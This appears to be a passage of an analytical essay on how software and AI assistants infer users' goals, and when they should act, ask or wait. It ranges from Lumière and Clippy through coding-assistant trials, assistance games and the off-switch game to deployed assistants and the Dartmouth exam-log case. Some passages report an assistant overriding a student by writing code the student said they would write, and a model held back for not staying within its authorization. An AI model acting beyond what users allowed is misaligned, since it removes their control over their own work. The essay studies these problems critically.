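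Newer systems can use a language model to explain the user's actions. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records a desktop session and has a model describe, for each step, what is on the screen, what the user is thinking, what they do and what should happen next. When a user types "GITHUB" into the search bar, the model writes that they want to find and possibly open the GitHub Desktop application. This is plausible, but someone looking for a folder with that name would type the same thing.

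The paper reports that its program had a higher success rate than existing systems on 361 desktop tasks. This is evidence that demonstrations help a program complete tasks, but the comparison doesn't test the stated reasons separately. When the program reuses a demonstration, it also receives a written task, which can supply a goal the recording left unclear.

### Ranking the reasons behind a selection

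Users may find it easier to recognise a reason than to put one into words. Gadhave, Görtler and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intent Behind Selections in Scatterplot Visualizations*, built a system that ranks possible reasons for selecting a group of points on a chart. It searches the data for clusters, outliers, trends and other patterns, then scores each pattern by its overlap with the selection. The basic score is the number of points in both the pattern and the selection, divided by the number in at least one of them.

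Suppose a user plots hotels by price and distance from the centre and selects three of them. All three belong to a cluster of five cheap hotels, which scores 3/5, or 0.6. They also belong to a group of four that no other hotel beats on both price and distance, which scores 3/4, or 0.75. The system ranks the second explanation higher and offers to add the fourth hotel. This is a reasonable guess, but the score takes no account of how often people look for each kind of pattern. (The system also has a probabilistic score that can include such priors.)

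Gadhave and colleagues score numerical ranges separately, lowering the score as the rules get more complicated. They do this because a long enough list of conditions on price and distance fits any selection perfectly, just as enough subgoals explain any path through a maze.

In the main experiment, 128 people selected assigned patterns in artificial data, both by hand and with the top three suggestions available. The suggestions had no labels, so participants had to judge each one by the points it would select. Five doctoral students had marked the correct points beforehand. The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last row comes from a second experiment with 130 people.

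| Assigned pattern | By hand | With a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| cluster | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| straight-line trend | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| curved trend | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| best combinations of two values | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| outliers, original algorithm | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| outliers, revised algorithm | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The original algorithm for outliers often suggested the wrong points, and people accepted them even though they had been doing better by hand. The researchers replaced the algorithm and ran the second experiment, in which suggestions helped, and they reported both results.

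Suggestions also slow users down, usually by 3 to 12 seconds on tasks that took between 21 and 37 seconds on average. Gadhave and colleagues argue that analysts should be glad to take a few seconds longer to be more accurate. That may be true for someone studying an important dataset, but the same delay on every click would be hard to tolerate on a booking site.

When participants accepted a suggestion, they chose the right type of pattern 70 percent of the time, according to the paper. They accepted a suggestion in 61 percent of trials in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second. Across all trials with suggestions available in the first experiment, participants accepted one of the right type in 978 of 2,268, or 43 percent. The researchers attribute the unused suggestions to participants saving effort. Some participants may also have found none of the suggestions right, and leaving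 out those trials would make the system look better than it is.

For curved trends, only 34 percent of the accepted suggestions were of the right type. Another third were clusters, about a fifth were straight-line trends, and the rest were sets of all the points except the outliers. Accuracy was still 0.95 because the different patterns covered nearly the same points, so the mistake hardly mattered for completing the selection. But the system also stores the pattern as the user's reason, so that it can repeat the selection when the data changes. A cluster and a curve that cover the same points now may cover different ones after an update.

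The list has no entry for "none of these patterns". The researchers considered adding one but couldn't see how to rank it against the others. Users can write their own note instead, which takes more effort than accepting a suggestion that is nearly right.

### Redesigning the interface

A designer can also change the interface, which waiting, asking and showing leave as it is. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, study how to change an environment so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible. They measure this with worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the largest number of steps someone can take along an optimal route while an observer still can't tell which goal they have.

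*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the measure for pairs of goals. If Π′ is the set of optimal plans for goal G′, and Π″ the set for goal G″, then

$$\mathrm{wcd}(G',G'') = \max\{\,|p| : p \text{ begins a plan in } \Pi' \text{ and a plan in } \Pi''\,\}$$

where |p| is the number of steps in p. The wcd of the whole environment is the highest value for any pair. A lower value means that goals become clear sooner.

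For example, a customer of a hotel site may want to cancel a booking or get an invoice for it. The menus allow these routes:

| Goal | Clicks |
|---|---|
| cancel | Account, Trips, the booking, Cancel |
| invoice, first route | Account, Trips, the booking, Invoice |
| invoice, second route | Account, Payments, the booking, Invoice |

A customer who takes the first route to the invoice makes three clicks that also fit cancelling, so the wcd is 3. If the designer removes the invoice link from the trips page, only the second route remains. The two goals then share only the click on "Account", so the wcd falls to 1, and getting an invoice still takes four clicks. Keren and colleagues also reduce the wcd by removing actions, and they provide a method for finding the best ones to remove.

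Because the measure depends only on the worst case, it can stay the same when a design improves. Suppose customers can also change a booking's dates by clicking Account, Trips, the booking and Change. The first three clicks are the same as for cancelling, so the wcd stays at 3 whether or not the designer moves the invoice link, even though moving it makes it easier to recognise when a customer wants an invoice. The measure also doesn't account for how often people take each route. If nearly everyone already looked for invoices under "Payments", moving the link would make little practical difference.

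Removing actions can make goals easier to tell apart, but it can also make a site worse. Without the button for sorting by price, people who want the cheapest hotel would have to page through the results, while people who want a particular hotel could stop when they found it. In the earlier example, reaching the cheapest hotel would then take six clicks instead of four. Researchers in this field often rule out changes that lengthen the shortest route to a goal.

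Adding a shortcut may work better on the hotel site. With a "stay again" button, people who want a hotel they know have little reason to sort by price. If the share of them who do so falls from nine in ten to one in ten, the first search alone gives "the cheapest hotel" a probability of 0.675, "any decent hotel" 0.30 and "this particular hotel" 0.025. The button separates two goals that repeated identical visits could not, and it saves some users a search. But too many such buttons would clutter the page, and regular customers would have to relearn the layout.

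The tests in the 2014 paper show that the method can calculate and reduce the wcd of a model. But people take detours that the model leaves out. A customer looking for an invoice may open "Trips" by mistake and go back. If the designer allows for two wasted clicks, the sequence Account, Trips, back fits both goals on the redesigned site, and the wcd is 3 again. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, by Keren, Gal and Karpas, extends the measure to agents that take detours, whether by mistake or on purpose.

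How soon a user's goal can be recognised depends on what the log records as well as on the menu's design. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts how many steps an agent can take before the recorded part of its route reveals the goal. If the hotel's log omits the choice between "Trips" and "Payments", both routes on the redesigned site look the same until the last click, so the wcd is again 3. The paper proposes adding sensors, which in software means recording more of what people do.

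An interface that reveals users' goals early reveals them to anyone who can read the log. Hotel customers may welcome this, but a patient booking a clinic appointment may not want their employer's monitoring software to reveal the reason by the second click. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* therefore includes the opposite aim, goal privacy, in which the designer makes routes to different goals look alike for as long as possible. The clinic could use the same first few clicks for every kind of appointment and ask for the reason only on the final screen, but an assistant watching those clicks would also have to wait until then to infer it.

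## Trials of assistants that act on an inferred goal

An assistant that waits until it is certain of a user's goal will often be too late to help, but if it acts earlier it will sometimes help with the wrong thing. How sure it needs to be before acting depends on how much a correct guess helps the user and how much a wrong one hinders them.

### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derives a rule from four possible outcomes: the assistant acts or does nothing, and the user does or doesn't have the goal it suspects. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. Let b be the benefit of acting over doing nothing if they have it, and c the cost of acting if they don't. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

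$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose a user has sorted hotels by price and booked the first one, and the assistant could switch the booking to a cheaper hotel that has just become available. The switch is worth 2 to a user who wants the cheapest hotel. For any other user it is a loss of 6, because they have to notice the change and undo it. The threshold is then 6/8, or 0.75. After one search the probability of "the cheapest hotel" was 0.56, so the assistant should leave the booking alone. After the second search, in another city, it was 0.91, so the assistant may switch the booking. Repeating the first search would never have been enough, because the probability would approach 0.75 without reaching it.

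Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user. Suppose a question reduces the value to the user by 1 because of lost time and attention, whatever they want, and that they answer truthfully. The table gives the expected value of each option.

| Probability of the goal | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −2.80 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.12 | −1.52 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

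Asking is best when the probability that the inferred goal is right is between 0.5 and 0.83. If k is the loss from asking, this range runs from k/b to 1 − k/c. Being able to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting, here from 0.75 to 0.83. If that loss were above 1.5, the range would disappear, and the assistant should either act or keep quiet.

The harm done by acting or not acting also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less of their work. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

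The rule needs an accurate probability, though. If an assistant is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports a probability of 0.91, switching the booking loses the user 0.4 on average. Someone also has to specify how bad each mistake would be, and a designer may not know how much a user minds a wrong booking.

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An assistant can do the same when the possible goals differ in how specific they are. If it can't tell whether someone wants a particular sushi restaurant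 or any restaurant nearby, it can show a map of the area.

Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. The paper doesn't report whether LookOut saved anyone time.

### Hidden experts and false confirmation

The work on LookOut followed a larger project at Microsoft. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes a system for inferring what Excel users needed. The researchers first tested whether people could do this. They gave spreadsheet tasks to participants of varying skill and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice on a second monitor. In fact, an expert in another room, who didn't know what the tasks were, watched their screen and typed the advice.

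The experts could infer users' goals, but they found it hard. They were typically unsure what a user was trying to do and whether advice would be worth giving, and sometimes they understood the goal only after a period of confusion. They knew Excel well and could see every mouse movement, so much of the difficulty must have come from the evidence.

Participants read the advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, many got distracted and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more advice along the same lines.

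Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a user wants a chart, and suggests the chart menu. The user opens it. Without the suggestion, 80 percent of users who wanted a chart would have opened that menu, but only 5 percent of the others. If the expert uses those rates, the probability that the user wants a chart rises to 80 percent. But after the suggestion, perhaps 90 percent of users who wanted a chart and 60 percent of the others would open the menu, out of curiosity or politeness. The correct probability is then only 27 percent. Researchers who judge an inferred goal by how users respond to help risk the same mistake unless they allow for the effect of the help.

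With practice, the experts gave advice less often, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The paper gives no counts of wrong guesses or misled users, so it shows that false confirmation happens but not how often.

### From events to an offer of help

The experts had relied on cues such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or closing a window soon after opening it. Horvitz and colleagues built these cues into a Bayesian network. The network allowed for more than one explanation of a pause, such as the user looking for help or being distracted by something unrelated.

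Excel supplied only low-level events, such as opening a menu, so the researchers wrote a small language for turning events into observations. It could describe events that followed one another within a certain time, an event that kept recurring, or a period in which the user did nothing. They used it to define patterns such as "menu surfing". The language could also treat saving a file from the keyboard and from the toolbar as the same action, and it adjusted its time limits to each user's working speed.

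Older actions are weaker evidence of what a user wants now, so the system gradually reduced their weight. Experts chose how long each kind of observation kept its full weight and how quickly the weight then fell, until the observation no longer had any effect. They could set the rate as a half-life measured in user actions. With full weight for 5 actions and a half-life of 10, a search through the menus would keep half its weight after 15 actions and a quarter after 25. Because this version counts actions instead of minutes, evidence doesn't lose weight while the user is away. But if a user stops work on a chart to correct forty cells, the system will give little weight to the earlier work on the chart, even though the user still wants it.

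The finished prototype covered about 40 problems Excel users have. It estimated which problem the user was likely to have and, separately, how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. If the second estimate passed a threshold, it showed suggestions in a small window. In one example, the window appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

Users set the threshold with a slider that *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, calls a "volume control" for interruptions. The slider let them express how much they minded unwanted help without giving a number. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared. The system didn't repeat the offer until its estimate of the most likely problems changed.

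### What the Office Assistant left out

In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, the animated character known as Clippy. It drew on Lumière, but according to Horvitz and colleagues, its models were much shallower and covered up to thousands of goals per program. It kept no record of a user's skill, used only a few recent actions, and didn't combine those actions with the words of a typed question. It also left out the part of Lumière that determined when to offer help unasked, and it used Bayesian inference only when a user asked for help.

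Horvitz writes that the Office team used relatively simple rules to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. This account is convenient for him because it clears his own research of blame for the interruptions. But the 1998 paper, which thanks the Office team warmly, reports that the product left out unrequested help based on inference. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Assistant as offering help based on inferences from what users did in Word. That may be loosely true, in that a rule reacts to an action, but such rules didn't weigh the probability of a goal against the harm of interrupting.

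SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* lists some of the reasons people disliked the Office Assistant. Experienced users found it condescending, and new users got tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, said that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. Someone who has dismissed a tip ten times probably doesn't want it, and an assistant that kept a lasting record of each user could have stopped showing it. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007, according to Tom's Hardware. The Assistant's failure is good evidence that people dislike repeated interruptions, but little evidence of whether Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt would have worked.

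### Programming assistants that speak first

Language models can make sense of half-finished work far better than the systems of the 1990s. Programming is a convenient place to test them because the code shows much of what a programmer is trying to do. Chen and colleagues had 65 students work on Python tasks for 40 minutes, half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one of three proactive versions. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

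The proactive assistant read the code and offered up to three suggestions at a time, each summarised in a sentence that the user could expand. It made no suggestions while the user was typing and waited at least 20 seconds between offers, but responded at once if the program produced an error. One version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. Another waited only 5 seconds between offers and gave five suggestions at a time.

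| Version | Increase in tests passed | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| suggestions with a preview of the changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| more frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but they don't isolate the effect of offering help unasked, because only the proactive assistants had access to the user's code. One participant called the ordinary version "pretty useless" because it lacked context. A fairer comparison would have given both assistants the code and let only one offer help unasked.

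People solved more problems with the frequent version than with ordinary chat, yet fewer than half preferred it. Some called it distracting and annoying. Its users opened more suggestions per task than people with the slower version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was significant. An assistant tuned only to raise the number of completed tasks could therefore interrupt people more than they want. The frequent version also gave the model less detailed instructions, so timing may not explain the whole drop in preference.

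Participants also proposed letting users type in a description of their task, because some suggestions were based on a slight misunderstanding of it. That would make some of the goal inference unnecessary.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which actions should prompt an offer. Eighteen students each did three programming tasks, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with proactive versions. The assistant used a 2023 version of GPT-4. The proactive versions checked whether to step in when a student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, selected some code for 15 seconds or did nothing for 30 seconds.

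The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3 percent of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 34.7 percent, and found 12.1 percent disruptive, meaning they stopped to look and then dismissed or reversed what the assistant had done. If the ignored interventions did no harm, stepping in was worthwhile on average as long as the harm of a disruption was less than 4.4 times the benefit of an engagement. But engagement included merely replying to a message, so some of it may have been the kind of false confirmation that misled the experts in Lumière.

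Several of the triggers were ambiguous. The assistant could treat a comment as a request for code, but one student wrote comments as "helpful little notes for myself". Some students habitually selected code to keep their attention on it. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, which made it a bad time to interrupt. Offers worked better after a student had pasted code (73.1 percent engagement) or run the program (66.7 percent). Running a program is a clearer sign, because the student has finished a step and is waiting for a result. Even then, three students welcomed help after an error while two opposed it.

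On average, students rated the disruption at 1.56 out of 7 for the assistant that only answered requests and 4.61 for a proactive one. A proactive version with a visible cursor and conversations attached to particular lines was rated 3.78, which wasn't significantly different from the other proactive version. Students took about 19 seconds to make sense of each response from the proactive versions, compared with 34.5 seconds for the assistant that only answered requests. But they took about 17 minutes per task with each assistant, with no significant difference, so the claim that proactive help made them more efficient is based on only part of their work.

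In one case, the assistant asked whether it or the student should write an import statement. The student said they would do it, and the assistant replied "Great" and wrote it anyway.

### Help after the work is done

An assistant can avoid interrupting people by waiting until they have finished. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that watches a recording of someone working in Excel and then suggests a better method. In one recording, a participant tidied a column of genders by repeatedly using Find and Replace, and then had to replace "Womenomen" with "Woman". The system suggested a formula that would tidy the whole column.

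Help at this point is much less risky. The user has already saved their work, so a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to read. If that loss is 0.5 and the benefit of a good suggestion is 2, the threshold for offering one falls from 0.75 to 0.2. But the help comes too late for the current task, so it is worth much less to someone who won't repeat it.

The system, which uses GPT-4.1, takes one frame from the recording every five seconds and lists the user's actions. In a separate test on 25 recordings of short, assigned operations, it recovered actions with an F1 score of about 90 percent. The score does not measure how well it recovered goals. The system missed bolding in 58 percent of the sessions where someone had bolded text, partly because quick actions can fall between two frames.

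Twenty people who regularly used spreadsheets then worked on a data problem and compared three suggestions from the system with three from Excel Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Excel. They rated the system's suggestions as more relevant, clearer and more useful, and most preferred it overall. They also found the system less effort to use, but this isn't surprising, because it had already observed their work, while Copilot needed a written description. The study measured people's opinions of the suggestions, not whether the suggestions improved their later work. Four participants wanted suggestions during the task, which would bring back the problem of interruptions.

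### Trials from 2026

More recent trials have taken place outside the laboratory, but they are still small. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed software developers at work for five days, with usage data from 18 machines and questionnaires from 15 people. The assistant stepped in 229 times, when a request was unclear, when a developer had declined an AI edit, or when they had committed a change (saved finished work to the project's history). Engagement after commits stayed steady over the five days, and the paper concludes that repetition didn't make this help less useful. But only 8 machines were still active on the fifth day, so people who had grown tired of the suggestions may be missing from the later data.

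One developer made an unclear request, asking the assistant to "simplify" some code, and was surprised that it needed more information. Several developers seemed to know exactly what they wanted but preferred to keep their requests short, so even a stated goal may leave several candidates open.

Other assistants ask users for their goals in advance. *ITO* (2026), an assistant that organises browser tabs, has a mode that interrupts people when they stray from a goal they have declared. Eleven people tried it in a field study and felt the interruptions were justified because they had committed to the goal themselves. They had all taken part in an earlier laboratory study of the system and volunteered again, so they may like it more than most people would. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers used a proactive assistant for a week and customised it to plan what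 help they would want later. They felt its timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment, which makes timing hard to separate from goal inference for these writers.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) reused the method of the Lumière study, in which a hidden person played the assistant. Its researchers examined 70 occasions when this person stepped in, for example to correct someone who seemed to have misread a chart, and compared what users said and did before and after. A misread chart is a good reason to step in, because the correction is useful whether the user is writing a report or only curious. The researchers describe the cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such help is right.

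Simulated users make larger tests possible. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model plays the user and decides whether to accept an assistant's proposals, reject them or gather more information first. The simulated user directly accepted 72.1 percent of proposals from the best assistant, a Claude model, and rejected 7.8 percent. These figures must exclude unfinished cases, because between 62 and 80 percent of proposals, depending on the model, reached a ten-turn limit while the user was still gathering information. Many proposals came too early, such as a suggestion to schedule a meeting based on an email the user hadn't read yet. The simulation can detect such bad timing, but finding out how much it annoys people requires human users.

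### Assistants that stay uncertain

Horvitz's rule compares options for a single decision, but help usually takes many steps, and each step can reveal more about the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a mathematical model of this process, called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as the person acts. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its updated beliefs.

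Uncertainty about a user's goal changes which actions are helpful. Suppose the hotel a user clicked on has one room left. An assistant that had settled on "the cheapest hotel" might let the room go when a cheaper one appeared elsewhere. An assistant in an assistance game, still uncertain about the goal, would have a reason to hold the room if this were free. The hold does little harm under any of the three candidate goals, and it protects the user if they wanted that hotel. The assistant can then see what the user does next.

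A user who knows that the assistant is learning from their clicks also has a reason to behave differently. They might open the hotel's page and spend longer on the location to show why they want it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it would wrongly infer a strong interest in maps.

In a later paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that uncertainty can also give an assistant a reason to let people stop it. In the booking example with a probability of 0.56, switching the hotel outright has an expected value of −1.52. If the user can veto the switch at no cost and knows what they want, proposing it has an expected value of 1.12, because the user blocks it when it would do harm. An assistant that is certain of the goal gains nothing from a veto, which is dangerous if it is wrong about the goal.

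Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, applied them to building in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. That is too many for a program to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict what the person would do next and which changes would be rewarded. The assistant used these predictions to plan ahead. This assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

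This is evidence that an assistant can be useful long before it knows the exact goal. If every building that still seems possible has a floor, the assistant can lay the floor and leave the roof for later. But mistakes in placing blocks are unusually easy to fix, since a person can remove a wrong one. A mistaken payment or email is much harder to undo.

An assistance game also requires assumptions about how behaviour relates to goals, and their accuracy limits what the assistant can learn. If its model wrongly treats hesitation as a sign of care, more observations may make the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. Here too, a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the user does.

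### Help without inferring a goal

Vivek Myers and colleagues propose avoiding the inference altogether in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions determine what happens next. One can measure it by how much information an action A carries about a later state S⁺, starting from the current state s:

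$$I(A; S^{+} \mid s) = H(S^{+} \mid s) - H(S^{+} \mid A, s)$$

H is entropy, measured in bits. If a screen has four buttons that lead to four different pages, and a user is equally likely to press any of them, the entropy of the result is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same error message, it is zero. An assistant that fixes the error gives the user more control over which page they reach, without knowing which one they wanted.

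On the booking site described earlier, the assistant could add a button that books a good room directly. If the button replaced the route through the hotel's page, it would disappoint the user who enjoys reading about hotels. If the assistant keeps that route, this user can ignore the button, while the user who just wants a good room gets one sooner. The assistant then helps one user without harming the other, even though it can't tell them apart.

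Myers and colleagues made the method work in larger environments than earlier versions could handle. Their version outperformed earlier methods on artificial test problems and worked in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. The partners were simulated, so these experiments don't show whether people would find the help useful.

More options aren't always better. A tired traveller who wants a bed may be worse off with forty hotels to choose from than with two. Many goals also require giving up options. Booking a non-refundable room rules out the other hotels, so an assistant designed only to keep choices open would have a reason to delay the booking, even if the user had already decided. Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's, for example when an assistant holds the last room in town for a user who may not need it.

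The measure also depends on which outcomes the system counts as different. If it counts every shade of the site's background as a separate outcome, a colour picker adds more to the user's empowerment than a working payment button. A designer can correct this by counting only the differences that matter to users, but that requires knowing something about what users want.

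## Deployed systems and documented wrong inferences

Most of those trials had no more than a few dozen participants. By the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Meta were offering similar help to the public, with assistants that draw on people's screen activity, messages and locations.

### What current assistants record

Google released Proactive Assistance with the Pixel 11 phone. According to Keverenge's *One of the Pixel 11's exclusive features is already showing up* (2026), it can use the screen, notifications, location and any apps the user chooses to include. It might suggest a restaurant that came up in a conversation, or show a loyalty card when the user is in the shop. Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* (2026) describes the phone offering to book a table when its owner is texting about dinner. The owner may want a table, but may also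 be turning down the invitation or complaining about last night's meal. A wrong guess does little harm because the phone only makes an offer.

In April, before the release, Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* reported text in Google's app stating that all processing happens on the phone, in an encrypted environment. The finished feature may differ. Google says its Gemini assistant can also go beyond suggestions and carry out multi-step tasks across more than 40 apps (Kumari, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence brings proactive assistance to Pixel 11, Watch 5, Buds*).

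OpenAI's Computer History, released for Macs in August 2026, is the closest to the interaction logs used in research. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, and turns them into notes that ChatGPT can search. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), state that Computer History takes no screenshots, records no sound and is off by default. It replaced Chronicle, which used screenshots. The change is good for privacy but may make goals harder to infer. If the log contains only the events OpenAI lists, it omits the options the user passed over, which made the truck with 12-inch wheels ambiguous.

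*ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* (9to5Mac) reports that the events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI processes them on its servers and says it doesn't keep them there. The notes remain on the Mac until the user deletes them, so a wrong conclusion can outlast the evidence for it. A user who finds a note in October about what they were trying to do in August can delete it, but can no longer check which clicks it came from. The notes are also unencrypted, and *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) points out that any program running under the same account could read them.

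Microsoft's Recall, which became generally available on certain Windows computers in April 2025, takes regular snapshots of the screen and lets the user search them. Microsoft says the snapshots are encrypted and stay on the computer. Recall leaves most of the interpretation to the user, who is more likely to remember why a page was open than a program is to guess correctly.

OpenAI's "dots", launched on 29 September 2026, go furthest in acting for the user. They work mainly from connected accounts, such as email and calendars, and use websites through a cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user must also approve every purchase.

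| System | What it uses | Where processing happens | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | screen snapshots | on the computer | finds past screens |
| Computer History | clicks, typing, shortcuts, app switches | on OpenAI's servers, with notes kept on the Mac | recalls past work, may suggest automations |
| Proactive Assistance | screen, notifications, location, chosen apps | on the phone, according to text from before the release | suggests information and actions |
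| dots | connected accounts, websites | largely in the cloud | suggests and acts |

The television is a well-chosen example because almost anyone would like $300 back, whatever they wanted the television for. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot can flag sales deals that have gone quiet and draft follow-up messages. The user's goal is harder to infer here, because a salesperson who hasn't written to a customer for three weeks may have forgotten, may be waiting for the customer's new budget, or may have decided the deal isn't worth having. A draft is harmless in all three cases, as long as the dot doesn't send it.

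OpenAI says dots have become better at knowing when to go ahead and when to check with the user, but its announcement gives no figure for how often they are right. Press accounts of Google's feature don't give one either. Siegler (2026), an investor, writes in *Profoundly Proactive* that his impression from early use was that dots and Muse, Meta's rival assistant, struck a good balance between being helpful and being annoying. He also warns that people will turn off an assistant that is too forward or seems to know too much.

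Approval guards against only some errors. The CBS News article *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that, the day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorization. An assistant with that fault could understand a user's goal perfectly and still do something the user hadn't allowed.

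OpenAI plans to collect much more data. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" (IANS, *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance*, 2026). He said that users would control what it could access, that it would carry out tasks only when authorised, and that he expected it to be useful within about six months. The extra context would settle some ambiguities. For example, a call about a job interview would explain a hotel booking. But it would also include more material that reflects other people's goals, like the phishing email that one system in an earlier trial took as a sign of the recipient's own interests.

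### The Dartmouth exam logs

Users can dismiss a bad suggestion, but they have less control when an institution uses their logs to decide whether they did something wrong. The best-documented case is from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, which accused 17 students of cheating in March 2021. Natasha Singer and Aaron Krolik investigated it for the *New York Times* that May.

Students were taking exams remotely because of the pandemic. Software blocked other material on the exam device, but the school also required students to keep a second device nearby as a backup. After a lecturer reported possible cheating, administrators suspected that students had used the second device to look things up on Canvas, the course materials website. Technical staff reviewed Canvas records for more than 3,000 completed exams, looking for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a page related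 to an exam question. They took this sequence as a sign that a person was reading and choosing where to go next.

The search produced 38 possible cases. The school dropped some immediately because a professor had told students to use Canvas. It charged 17 students. In each case, the records had at least two possible causes. The student might have opened the page to find an answer, or a device might have contacted Canvas by itself. Students often left dozens of course pages open on phones and laptops and rarely logged out. Singer and Krolik found that these pages could generate activity records when nobody was using the device.

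The subject of the page did little to distinguish these causes. A student who had revised neurology the night before a neurology exam would have neurology pages open, so automatic activity would also tend to come from relevant pages. Searching so many exams also made coincidental matches likely. If each of the 38 cases came from a single exam, innocent activity could have produced all of them by matching the pattern in about 1.3 percent of exams.

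Better evidence was available in principle. The complete records could have shown whether the activity continued at the same intervals before and after the exam, or at four in the morning, as automatic activity might. They could also have shown how long each page was active and whether Canvas had marked the request as automatic. Investigators could have checked whether the page contained the answer, and in one case a professor told the committee that it did not. The school could have tested its method by leaving a logged-in phone untouched during a mock exam and checking whether its search flagged the owner for cheating.

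Students told Singer and Krolik that they hadn't received complete records. Some had less than 48 hours to respond to the charges, and some had two minutes to speak at an online hearing. Nine pleaded guilty. One of them, Sirey Zhang, said he hadn't cheated but had pleaded guilty after the student affairs office suggested that showing remorse would lead to a better outcome. A guilty plea is usually strong evidence, but it is much weaker when innocent people also have a reason to make one. The experts in the Lumière study made a similar mistake when they took users' reactions to their advice as proof that the advice was right.

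The school dismissed seven cases and punished the other ten students with penalties ranging from a failed course to expulsion. Its dean, Duane Compton, argued that the dismissals showed how careful the process had been. They do show that the committee was willing to change its mind. But they also gave reason to doubt the other cases, because administrators accepted that automatic activity had probably produced the records in at least one of the dismissed cases.

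In June 2021, Compton dismissed all the remaining charges, citing new information from the company behind Canvas, and apologised to the students. By then they had spent about three months facing the loss of their medical careers. The dismissal shows that the school couldn't establish cheating from those records, but it doesn't prove that none of the students cheated.

### Time away from the keyboard

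Workplace monitoring often has the opposite problem, because employers draw conclusions from a lack of activity. In August 2022, Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram reported in the *New York Times* on social workers at the American company UnitedHealth whose laptops marked them as idle when they stopped typing. Some had stopped because they were talking to patients in drug treatment. Kantor and Sundaram also described a finance executive, Carol Kraemer, whose employer paid her only for the minutes in which its software detected work. The software did not detect the time she spent thinking or reading on paper.

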